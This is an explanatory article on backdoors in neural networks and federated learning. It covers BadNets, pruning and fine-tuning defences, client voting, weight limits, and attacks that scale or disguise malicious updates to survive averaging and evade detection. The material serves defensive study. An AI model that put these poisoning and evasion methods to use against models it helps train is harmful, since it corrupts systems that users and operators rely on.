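# Hiding backdoors in the spare capacity of neural networks, and finding them in federated learning

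## Federated learning, backdoors and spare capacity

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network works normally on other inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an example that later papers still repeat, a backdoored classifier of American road signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. It classified stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them.

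The attacker in that example was a company to which a customer had outsourced all the training. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model, and any of them may be dishonest. Each participant keeps its own data and sends model changes to a server, which averages them. Researchers studying backdoors planted this way often note that neural networks usually have more units and weights than their task needs, and that the surplus can hold a backdoor.

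### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google with phones in mind. A model that predicts the next word on a keyboard learns best from what people really type, and people type passwords and private messages, so the aim was to learn from the text without collecting it. The phones are the clients; in other settings hospitals or banks play that part. The algorithm, federated averaging, remains the most widely used aggregation rule according to the survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. A round goes like this:

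1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current model, that is, the full list of its weights, wₜ.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data for a few passes, nudging the weights after every small batch of examples in the direction that lowers the error.
3. Client k sends back the result. The difference between the model it returns and the model it received is its update, Δₖ.
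4. The server averages the updates, giving each a weight in proportion to nₖ, the number of training examples the client holds, and adds the average to the old model:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here n is the total number of examples held by the selected clients. The server then sends the new model to a fresh subset of clients, and the next round begins.

The formula varies slightly between papers. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), who propose a defence in *TrojanDam*, use a plain average over the selected clients. A plain average doesn't depend on how many examples each client reports, which is an advantage because a dishonest client can lie about that number, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) multiply the sum of the updates by η/N, where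 N is the number of all enrolled clients and η is a step size that the server sets. In their image experiment N was 100 and η was 1, so each update entered the shared model at a hundredth of its size.

McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks weight by weight. The average was far worse than either network when the two had started from different random weights, but it beat both on the full training set when they had started from the same weights. Federated averaging works because it restores a common starting point at every round. This also helps an attacker, because a weight at a given position plays the same role on every client. If one client changes a weight, a diluted version of that change reaches the same weight in the shared model and stays there unless other clients' updates also change that weight.

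Those other updates differ considerably from one another because each person's phone holds that person's vocabulary and photographs. McMahan and colleagues treated such uneven client data as a defining feature of the problem. It makes attacks harder to detect, since an odd-looking update may come from an attacker or from somebody with unusual habits, and federated learning exists partly to learn from such users.

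### Who can see and change what

Every selected client receives the complete model, so an attacker who has taken over a client can inspect every weight as it stood in the rounds when that client took part. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker also controls the client's data, its training procedure and the weights it sends back, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker does not control the aggregation rule or the honest clients' training. Weaker attackers can only tamper with the training examples. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats this data poisoning as a special case of tampering with the update, since bad data produce a bad update, and conjectures that tampering with the update directly is more powerful.

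The server sees no training data, but individual updates leak information about that data, so some deployments hide them from the server too. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) proposed a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the combined result without learning what each user contributed. *CQSA* (2026), a recent proposal for such a protocol, acknowledges that hiding individual updates limits the server's ability to detect misbehaving clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues make the stronger claim that under secure aggregation the server cannot detect that a malicious model went into the average, let alone identify who sent it. Any defence that examines updates one at a time therefore has to run without secure aggregation or use some new cryptography.

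How often the attacker takes part also matters. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that a Japanese keyboard model at Google was trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round and 8.5 million different phones in all. Each phone therefore took part in a little over two rounds on average. In a consortium of hospitals, the same few members may take part in every round. Academic experiments often draw 10 clients per round from a pool of 100 and make one of them malicious, which is much closer to the hospital case than to the keyboard.

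Google has also begun to train keyboard models on servers instead of on phones. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload their encrypted training data once, and the training runs inside protected hardware that will decrypt the data only for programs published in advance. The operator cannot read the data. A compromised phone could presumably still upload bad examples, but it no longer computes an update, so it would have no weights to edit directly. This is an inference from the design, since the paper is about privacy and includes no backdoor tests. So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million weights, and most research on federated backdoors still assumes that phones compute the updates.

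### Why a good test score does not help

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Nguyen and colleagues define them in a way that most of the field follows:

main-task accuracy = (clean test inputs that the model labels correctly) / (all clean test inputs)

attack success rate = (triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output) / (all triggered inputs)

An attack counts as successful only when both fractions are high. They are measured on different inputs, so neither constrains the other. Two models can agree on every clean test image and disagree on every image that carries the trigger, so testing on clean images cannot tell them apart.

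Gu and colleagues showed how close a real network comes to this ideal. They trained a network that recognised handwritten digits to misread one digit as another whenever a single pixel in the corner was bright, and tried all 90 combinations of true and false digits. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network. On triggered images, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. In another experiment, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up. The backdoored network's error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honest one, so a customer choosing by test score would have picked the backdoored network.

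A test set can contain the trigger by chance, but the resulting errors may barely change average accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used what they call semantic backdoors, where the trigger occurs naturally, such as a green car that the model is to label a bird. The image collection they used contains 30 green cars, alongside 50,000 training images. Misclassifying all 30 would change average accuracy over a set of that size by less than a tenth of a percentage point. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that checking accuracy client by client may not be enough either.

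Backdoors differ from plain sabotage, in which the attacker wants the shared model to perform badly and the damage shows up in the test score. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier attack on collaborative training that poisoned a tenth of the data and made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time, and they note that any validation set would expose it. Aggregation rules designed against sabotage often fail against backdoors, because they are designed to filter out updates that would wreck the model, and a backdoor update leaves it working. If a backdoor's trigger happens to be present in every test input, however, the backdoor amounts to sabotage, whatever the attacker intended.

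A backdoor also differs from data hidden in the weights because it affects what the model computes. This makes it dangerous, but also gives a defender something to look for. A message written into the last digits of a few thousand weights would play no part in the model's computation, and a separate program would have to read it out.

### Where the room comes from

Gu and colleagues first imagine an attacker adding a small second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. But the customer specifies the number of layers and units in advance, and extra ones would be conspicuous, so the trigger detector has to fit inside the original network. Because it does fit, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) conclude in *Fine-Pruning* that the network must have had spare learning capacity.

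Designers usually choose a generous network size before training, and ordinary training lowers the error without requiring every unit to contribute. Engineers who wanted smaller and faster networks found that they could delete a significant fraction of the units with little loss of accuracy. Federated training shows a similar pattern. Dai and colleagues cite studies in which a very small number of weights account for most of the size of the combined honest update, while most weights hardly change. In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94% of the weights belong to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own text.

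"Spare" can mean several things, though, and the literature measures it in four ways.

The first is low activation on clean inputs, measured by running clean examples through the network and recording each unit's average output. Liu and colleagues call a unit dormant on an input when its output is exactly zero, while other authors use the word for units with little or no output on most inputs.

Low curvature of the loss is a more mathematical notion. The loss is the error that training tries to reduce. Near the end of training its slope is roughly zero, so moving weight j by an amount δ raises it by about

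½ Hⱼⱼ δ²

where Hⱼⱼ is the second derivative of the main-task loss with respect to that weight, an entry on the diagonal of what mathematicians call the Hessian matrix. If Hⱼⱼ is small, the weight can move a long way before anyone notices. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2021 attack that finds its hiding places with the Hessian and adds a penalty to keep the backdoor off weights that matter to the main task.

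A third measure is how much each weight has changed over recent rounds. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) aims its backdoor at weights that change little during training, on the assumption that honest clients will be slow to overwrite them.

The most direct test of whether a unit or weight is spare is to set it to zero and measure how much the loss on clean data rises. This takes a lot of computation in a large network because there are so many parts to test. Two units may also compensate for each other, so that removing either one is harmless but removing both raises the loss substantially.

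### A toy example

Take a single ReLU (rectified linear unit), the commonest kind of unit, which outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Give it a threshold of 0.8. If s is the score that the earlier layers assign to an input, the unit's output is

max(0, s − 0.8)

Ordinary inputs score at most 0.6, so the unit outputs 0. The trigger scores 1.0, and the unit outputs 0.2.

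An output of 0.2 is small, but the attacker also chooses the outgoing weight. Suppose the weight from this unit to the attacker's preferred class is 20, and on some image the rest of the network gives the correct class a score of 3.0 and the attacker's class 0.5. Without the trigger, the unit adds 20 × 0 = 0 to the attacker's class, and the correct class wins. With the trigger, it adds 20 × 0.2 = 4, which raises the attacker's class to 4.5 and changes the prediction.

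Clean accuracy is unchanged, because every output on every ordinary input is exactly the same as before. Raising the outgoing weight from 20 to 2,000 would not change that. A defender who ranks units by average activation on clean data finds this one at the bottom of the list, with an average of zero. Permanently setting the unit to zero removes the 4 points without changing any ordinary predictions.

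Further training on clean data, however, would not directly repair the damage. The correction to each outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output, which is 0, and the corrections to its incoming weights are also 0 because a ReLU is flat below its threshold. Honest clients who never meet the trigger can still disturb the backdoor indirectly. Their training keeps changing the earlier layers, so the scores drift, and the trigger may eventually score only 0.7, too low to activate the unit. Training settings that shrink all weights slightly at each step would also weaken the backdoor.

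Getting the unit into a shared model is harder than designing it. Suppose one client's update counts for a hundredth of the combined update, and only the unit's outgoing weight still has to be set. If the client changes that weight by 20, the shared model's weight changes by only 0.2. The unit then adds 0.04 points, which is too little to have an effect. This is why attackers are interested in enlarging their updates or taking part many times.

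### When the measures disagree

All four measures pick out the toy unit. It does not activate on clean inputs, the clean loss is flat around its weights, honest training does not change those weights, and removing the unit does not increase the clean loss. The measures are less clear-cut in real networks.

A unit that responds only to a rare kind of input, say one in a thousand, has a very low average activation, yet removing it may ruin the model's answers on those inputs. Conversely, a unit can be active on every image but have outgoing weights near zero, so removing it would barely change the model's output.

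Curvature and removal can part company because curvature describes small movements and removal may be a large one. Take a weight of 10 with a second derivative of 0.01. By the formula above, setting it to zero raises the loss by about 0.5. A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 1 sits in a valley a hundred times steeper, and setting it to zero costs only 0.005. (The formula is itself a rough guide over a distance as long as 10.)

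A lack of recent change is perhaps the least reliable sign that a weight is dispensable. A weight the model depends on heavily may have stopped moving because it reached the right value long ago. The embedding of a rare word hardly changes because few training examples contain the word, but it matters whenever somebody types it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that honest updates largely cancel one another out late in training, so weights of every kind begin to show little change. This is a serious problem for a defender deciding which weights to delete, but it may not matter much to an attacker who wants a backdoor to last, since the attacker mainly needs others to leave the weights alone.

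The measures also differ in the information needed to compute them. Average activation, curvature and the effect of removal all require clean data similar to the clients' data, which the server does not have. For this reason, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* argues that pruning defences cannot work directly in a federation. Recent change can be computed from successive versions of the shared model alone.

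The word "neuron" has two meanings in this literature. It normally means one unit of a network or, in an image network, one channel, which is a single filter applied across the whole picture. Liu and colleagues prune neurons in this sense. Dai and colleagues use the word for a single weight, and report more than 140,000 "active neurons" in one image classifier. One of the digit recognisers in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues has 608 neurons in the usual sense (32 channels, then 64, then a layer of 512 units) and 1,663,370 weights. Pruning 1% of its neurons would mean deleting six units in the first sense or more than 16,000 weights in the second.

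## Dormant backdoor neurons and the first pruning defences, 2017 to 2020

Units much like the toy one exist in real networks. In their backdoored digit recognisers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to respond only to the trigger, the bright pixels in the corner. They found no such filters in their backdoored road-sign network, perhaps because signs, and the stickers on them, appear in photographs at many sizes and angles. A network may need several layers to detect the stickers.

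The last convolutional layer of the road-sign network was more revealing. Gu and colleagues compared its average outputs on clean photographs with its average outputs on photographs containing the trigger. Three groups of units were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other units.

This comparison alone could not prove that the three groups caused the wrong answers, but an experiment meant to strengthen the attack gave better evidence. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of the American network and retrained only the later layers, using clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. When they multiplied the incoming weights of the three groups by 20 before retraining, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, and multiplying by 100 lowered it to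 30.8%.

Accuracy on clean signs fell too, to 68.3% and 59.4%, possibly because units that are silent on clean data can still be close to activating. In the toy unit, doubling the incoming weights would lift the score of some ordinary inputs above the threshold.

### Pruning the quiet units

If a backdoor depends on units that clean inputs leave quiet, a defender can remove it without knowing the trigger. Two of the three BadNets researchers tried this the following year in *Fine-Pruning*. Their defender is the customer from *BadNets*, who has some clean examples that the training company has never seen. The procedure of Liu and colleagues goes like this:

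1. Run the clean examples through the network and record the average output of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the unit with the lowest average and measure accuracy on the clean examples again.
3. Continue in ascending order until accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.
4. Train what remains of the network on clean data for a short time.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer because deleting a unit there has a larger effect than deleting one earlier on.

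In practice, pruning went through roughly three phases. The defender first deleted units that were inactive on all inputs, which changed neither clean accuracy nor attack success. The defender then deleted units that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and attack success fell. Finally, the defender began deleting units needed for clean inputs, clean accuracy fell, and the procedure stopped.

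Liu and colleagues tried the first three steps on three backdoored networks. One recognised the faces of 1,283 people, and identified anybody wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. Another recognised spoken digits, and reported the next digit up when the audio contained a certain noise. The third detected road signs, and misclassified any sign with a sticker, with no particular target class. They stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than four percentage points. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs.

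In all three networks, attack success collapsed suddenly once the defender had pruned between 68% and 82% of the units in the layer. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point, so most of the layer was spare in the sense that removing it barely affected the main task. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, not attack success, and so has to keep pruning until clean accuracy begins to fall.

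### An attacker who expects pruning

The defence assumes that the backdoor sits in units that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, but an attacker who knows about the defence can put it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues showed that a malicious trainer can teach the backdoor to units that clean inputs also use. The inactive units then serve as decoys, and pruning them does not remove the backdoor. Because a unit's output varies in size, the same unit can contribute to a correct answer at one level of activity and to the attacker's answer at another.

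Pruning did badly against this attack. On the face network, it disabled the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. On the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55 points instead of four. On the road-sign network, attack success stayed high even with pruning. In the speech and road-sign networks, clean and triggered inputs together activated only between 3% and 15% of the units in the last convolutional layer.

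The fourth step was the defenders' response, fine-tuning. Further training on clean data cannot directly correct a unit that is silent on clean data, as the toy example showed. But it does change units that clean inputs activate, and it does not reinforce their response to the trigger. An attacker who avoids pruning by using active units therefore exposes the backdoor to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is also much faster than training from scratch, taking under an hour for AlexNet, the network used for speech, compared with more than six days.

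The table gives the attack success rates that Liu and colleagues measured.

| Network | Where the backdoor sits | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | quiet units | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | active units | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | quiet units | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | active units | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Road signs | quiet units | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
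| Road signs | active units | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Combining pruning with fine-tuning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and it did at least as well as fine-tuning alone in every case. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect should therefore use both steps. The road-sign figures look worse partly because any wrong class counted as a success for the attacker.

The explanation fits the results only roughly, though. Fine-tuning alone should have left the face backdoor in place when it sat in quiet units, but it removed the backdoor completely. It should also have removed the speech backdoor from active units, but it reduced the attack's success by less than half. In the face case, the quiet units were presumably not all completely silent, and changes elsewhere in the network may have altered their inputs. The speech result is harder to explain.

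Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks with ReLU units. They pointed out that fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, and they could not rule out weights from which clean training would never remove the backdoor. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning might help, since enough noise amounts to training from scratch, but they did not establish how much would be needed.

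Fine-Pruning became a standard baseline. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found it was the third most popular. Researchers have since tried it on other targets, including backdoors in rarely changed weights, and it has not always worked well. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), heavier pruning brought attack success below 50% on some object detectors, but only by ruining the detectors.

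### Letting the clients vote

Fine-Pruning needs clean data throughout, which the server in a federation lacks. The clients have plenty, but one of them may be the attacker. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the clients measure the units and that the server combine their reports in a way that limits a dishonest client's influence. *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) is a revised version with more experiments.

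After training, the server sends the model to the clients, and each client records the average activation of every unit in the last convolutional layer on its own training data. Sending these averages back to the server might reveal something about the clients' data, and an attacker could report an enormous value for any unit it wanted to protect. Wu and colleagues therefore offer two coarser kinds of report.

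In the first, each client ranks the units from 1, the quietest, up to the number of units in the layer. The server averages the ranks:

R̄ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Here Rᵢₖ is the rank that client k gives to unit i, and N is the number of clients. The server prunes the units with the lowest averages first.

In the second method, the server sends the clients a pruning rate, say 40%. Each client votes 0 (prune) for the least active 40% of the units and 1 (keep) for the rest, and the server first prunes the units with the fewest votes to keep. Rates between 30% and 70% worked well in the experiments, but a server may have to try several, and each attempt takes another round of communication.

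With either kind of report, the server deletes units one by one until accuracy on a small validation set drops too far. This set can be far smaller than the one needed to measure every unit reliably. A server with no validation set can send the pruning order back to the clients and ask what accuracy they measure at different pruning rates, but the attacker can then lie about accuracy as well.

Suppose five clients rank five units by activity. Units A, B and C do useful work, D holds the backdoor and E is idle. Client 5 is the attacker. To keep D from being pruned, it reports D as the most active unit and A as the least active. The pruning rate for the vote is 40%, so each client votes to prune the two units it ranks least active (ranks 1 and 2).

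| Unit | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 (lying) | Average rank | Votes to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | 5 |
| D (backdoor) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| E (idle) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0 |

Without the liar, D would have an average rank of 1.25 and the server would delete it first. The lie moves D to second place, behind E. The server still deletes D before any useful unit, whichever kind of report it uses.

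A false rank does more damage in a larger layer. If the layer had 50 units and client 5 falsely ranked D at 50 while the four honest clients ranked it at 1, D's average would be 10.8, and the server would delete perhaps ten other units before it. A false vote adds only one vote whatever the layer's size, which is why Wu and colleagues proposed voting as the safer option. Neither method can withstand a dishonest majority. If three of the five clients sent client 5's false report, D would have three votes to keep it and A only two, so the server would delete A first.

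The server needs only the totals, so in principle it could collect the votes under secure aggregation without seeing individual votes. It would then need a way to check that nobody had submitted an out-of-range vote, such as 100.

Honest clients can also mislead the server when their data are uneven. In most of the experiments, each client held examples of only three of the ten classes. A client with no pictures of bags will see little activity in a unit that responds to bags, and may vote to prune it. The validation set guards against this if it includes pictures of bags.

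### Limiting extreme weights

Pruning on its own often failed, so Wu and colleagues added a step that does not depend on the clients' reports. The server calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of all the weights in the last convolutional layer and sets to zero every weight outside the range

μ − Δσ to μ + Δσ

With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 0.05 and Δ = 3, the server keeps only the weights between −0.15 and 0.15. It starts with a large Δ and lowers it in small steps until accuracy on the validation set starts to fall. It also normalises the model's inputs, so that an unusually large input can't take the place of a large weight.

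The reasoning is that, after pruning, more of the remaining units should support the correct class than the attacker's class. A minority of units can change the prediction to the attacker's class only if their weights or inputs are very large, like the outgoing weight of 20 in the toy example.

This argument fails when a backdoor can use many units with moderate weights. Wu and colleagues tested the step without any pruning on networks that read handwritten digits. In a small network with 16 units in the last convolutional layer, it cut average attack success from over 99% to 3.2%. In a larger one with 50 units, the revised paper reports that attack success after the step averaged 42.5% and reached 99.2% in the worst case. They suggest that the larger network had enough redundant units for the backdoor to work without large weights. Pruning deletes those units and leaves the backdoor more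 dependent on large weights, so each step makes up for a weakness in the other.

Between the two steps, the server can fine-tune the pruned model by running about ten more rounds of ordinary federated training. In Liu and colleagues' defence, the defender fine-tunes on trusted data to weaken the backdoor. Here fine-tuning serves to repair the main task, but because the attacker also takes part, it repairs the backdoor too. The server therefore limits extreme weights last.

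### What the defence achieved

The main results come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Both experiments had ten clients. One client was malicious in the Fashion-MNIST experiment. Four were malicious in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and each trained on a different part of the trigger. The figures below are the averages over nine target classes that Wu and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper.

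| Stage | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 88.1% | 99.7% | 72.4% | 87.6% |
| Pruning only | 82.8% | 23.6% | 71.9% | 46.6% |
| Pruning, then weight limits | 82.5% | 1.9% | 71.1% | 13.0% |
| Pruning, fine-tuning, then weight limits | 86.4% | 6.4% | 71.5% | 32.7% |

On the clothing pictures, the defence without fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 5.5 points. Fine-tuning reduced that loss to 1.7 points and left attack success at 6.4%, which many operators would probably accept. Fine-tuning was not worthwhile on the photographs, where it recovered 0.4 points of accuracy but raised attack success from 13.0% to 32.7%. For five of the nine target classes, the backdoor still worked between 39% and 50% of the time after fine-tuning.

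The averages for pruning alone are misleading. On Fashion-MNIST, pruning brought the attack success rate below 12% for seven target classes but left it at 93.6% and 87.7% for the other two. Limiting the weights then reduced those two rates to 0.2% and 3.2%.

The 2020 and 2022 papers report identical CIFAR-10 figures for each target class but describe different networks: one with four convolutional layers in 2020, and VGG11, a larger standard model, in 2022. It is unclear which network produced the figures.

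### Why pruning removed one backdoor and missed another

Wu and colleagues tested pruning on handwritten digits, using a network with 50 units in its last convolutional layer. They trained backdoors for 18 pairs of true and target digits and pruned each network without limiting its weights. When the trigger made the network read a 9 as a 1, the server deleted 37 units by ranking, and attack success fell from 100% to 0.4%. When the trigger made it read a 9 as a 5, the server deleted 39 units, but the backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time. Accuracy on clean digits was about 96% in both cases. Ranking brought attack success below 10% for five of the 18 pairs, and voting did so for seven.

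Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to shared units. In the successful case, the backdoor depended on units that clean digits hardly used, and the server pruned them while the main task was still intact. In the failed case, the backdoor used units that clean digits also needed. Those units ranked high, and the server stopped before reaching them because accuracy was already falling. Further pruning would eventually have destroyed both the backdoor and the classifier. The attacker had not tried to evade pruning, so the kind of overlap that Liu and colleagues produced on purpose can also arise unintentionally. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives the same explanation for a pruning failure in spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses.

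The sharing is inferred from how accuracy and attack success fell during pruning. For example, with a trigger that turned 9 into 0, attack success dropped only after accuracy had. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't explain why one target digit should lead to more sharing than another, and other results suggest that the digits may matter less than they seem. In separate runs, Wu and colleagues planted the 9-to-1 backdoor with five triggers of different sizes. Pruning removed only the backdoor with the nine-pixel trigger, and the other four kept success rates of nearly 97% or more. The server deleted fewer units in those runs, between 22 and 34, so it may have stopped just before it would have removed the others.

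Ranking and voting reports could also lead to opposite results on the same network. For the backdoor that turned a 1 into a 9, the server deleted 38 units with either method, but attack success was 99.9% after ranking and 0.3% after voting. The two lists of units must have differed, and a difference of a few units may have been enough. The success against the 9-to-1 backdoor is therefore better read as the result of one training run than as a property of those digits.

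Pruning again gave uneven results when other researchers tested it. *FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2024) pruned low-activity units in federated models with four malicious clients out of ten, using clean examples held by the server and no weight limits. With evenly distributed client data, pruning reduced attack success to 0.2% or less on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, attack success after pruning was 84.1%, 14.5% or 65.3%, depending on the target class. Results like these are one reason later defences looked for signs of a backdoor other than low activity.

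### How far the early evidence reaches

The federated experiments were small even for their time. In most of them, ten clients with equal amounts of data took part in every round, and the networks had only a few layers. One test had 50 clients, five of them malicious, with a random selection taking part in each round. The defence worked about as well in that test. In a federation of millions of phones, most would no longer be connected when the server requested their votes.

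Wu and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the defence. They report that false rankings, backdoors trained into active units and backdoors trained without extreme weights made almost no difference when a tenth of the clients were malicious, but they give no figures. In the revised version, they increased the number of attackers among ten clients. As the number grew, pruning stopped finding the backdoor because the attackers' reports protected it. The full defence still removed most of the backdoor's effect with more than half of the clients malicious, because the server can limit the weights without reports from clients.

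## From scaled updates to neurons injected in spare capacity, 2018 to 2021

Pruning removes a backdoor that has already reached the shared model. To get one there, an attacker must overcome the averaging, which in the toy example reduced a change of 20 in one weight to a change of 0.2. In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this by enlarging the malicious update before sending it. Their backdoors worked at once but faded after the attacker left. In *Deep Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning* (2021), Zhou, Xu and colleagues tried to slow the fading by steering the backdoor into weights the main task hardly needs. The idea has a sound mathematical basis, but their experiments give it only weak support.

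### Enlarging the update

Suppose ten clients take part in a round and the server takes a plain average of their updates. One weight in the shared model is 0.30, and the attacker wants it to be 0.50. An update of 0.20 shrinks to 0.02 in the average, so the weight only reaches 0.32. An update of 2.00 shrinks to 0.20, and the weight reaches 0.50.

The attacker does the same for every weight. If G is the current shared model, X is the backdoored model that the attacker has trained, and γ is the number by which the server divides each update, the attacker sends

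γ (X − G)

and the next shared model is approximately X. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. It is only approximate because the honest clients also change the weights, as the table shows for the weight that started at 0.30.

| Attacker's update | Sum of the nine honest updates | New value of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | −0.05 | 0.495 |
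| 2.00 | −0.90 | 0.41 |

The third row is typical of late training, when honest updates largely cancel each other out. Early in training, honest updates are large and often point in the same direction, so the attacker loses much of the intended change, as in the last row.

The enlargement factor γ was 100 in both main experiments. In the image experiment, the attacker trained on 27 photographs of green cars labelled as birds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three other green cars. After one malicious update, the shared model classified nearly all of them as birds, and its accuracy on the main task did not change. An attacker who only poisoned the training data and sent the update at its normal size failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

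Three photographs are a small test, but results were similar in the word-prediction experiment, where the attacker wanted the model to finish particular sentences with particular words, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". One malicious update could plant ten such backdoors at once. Each worked at least 90% of the time immediately afterwards, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

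In each round, the server picked 100 of the word predictor's roughly 80,000 clients. With eight compromised clients, the backdoor worked 50% of the time on average over 100 rounds. For the same effect, an attacker who only poisoned data needed 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% of all clients (about 2,000) according to its results section. Model replacement needed far fewer clients by either figure. The server would pick one of the eight only about once in 100 rounds on average, so the result also depends on a single injection surviving for many rounds.

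### Alternating training

Enlarging an entire update also enlarges whatever is peculiar to one client's data. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, therefore enlarged only the malicious part. In their main experiment, ten clients took part in every round, training a classifier on the Fashion-MNIST images of clothing. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker. This was not strictly a backdoor because it had no trigger, but the other clients' updates would dilute it in the same way.

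In the simple version of the attack, the malicious client trained on the sandal with the wrong label and multiplied the resulting change by ten. After three rounds, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still learned to classify other pictures well. The malicious client's own model was always more than ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the shared model, so a server that tested each client's model separately would have detected the malicious one.

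The improved version alternates between two kinds of training:

1. The client trains for one step on the sandal with the wrong label and multiplies the change by ten.
2. It then trains for several steps on correctly labelled pictures, without enlarging these changes. A penalty keeps its update close to the average of the other clients' previous updates.
3. It repeats both until the model gives the wrong answer for the sandal and good answers for everything else.

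The ordinary steps repair most of the damage from the enlarged step. The submitted model was then about as accurate as the shared one. The attack took slightly longer to work. By the third round, the shared model's confidence in the wrong answer was 0.34, compared with 0.93 under the simple version of the attack. By the fourth, it was 0.88, compared with 0.99.

Each group criticised the other's method. Bhagoji and colleagues objected that model replacement is ineffective until the shared model has nearly converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that large training steps on the malicious examples make the shared model forget them sooner, forcing the attacker to take part in every round.

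### Damage and forgetting

Bhagoji and colleagues found that when a client poisoned its data and then enlarged the whole update, the shared model performed worse on its main task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such loss, probably because their attacker trained slowly and mixed the backdoor images with many correctly labelled ones, so the model it substituted performed well. An attacker can apparently avoid most of the damage by training carefully.

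The size of the update is harder to hide. Under norm clipping, the server shrinks any update whose size exceeds a limit, which undoes the enlargement. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes clipping as necessary against model replacement and widely used in industrial systems. But clipping does not stop an attacker who controls enough clients. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined it with random noise, the attack still worked if about 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round were malicious. Limits strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

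The network can also forget the backdoor. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on one task and then on another abruptly loses the first because the new training changes weights that the first task needs. In a federation, the backdoor is the earlier task, and every round without the attacker trains the network on something else.

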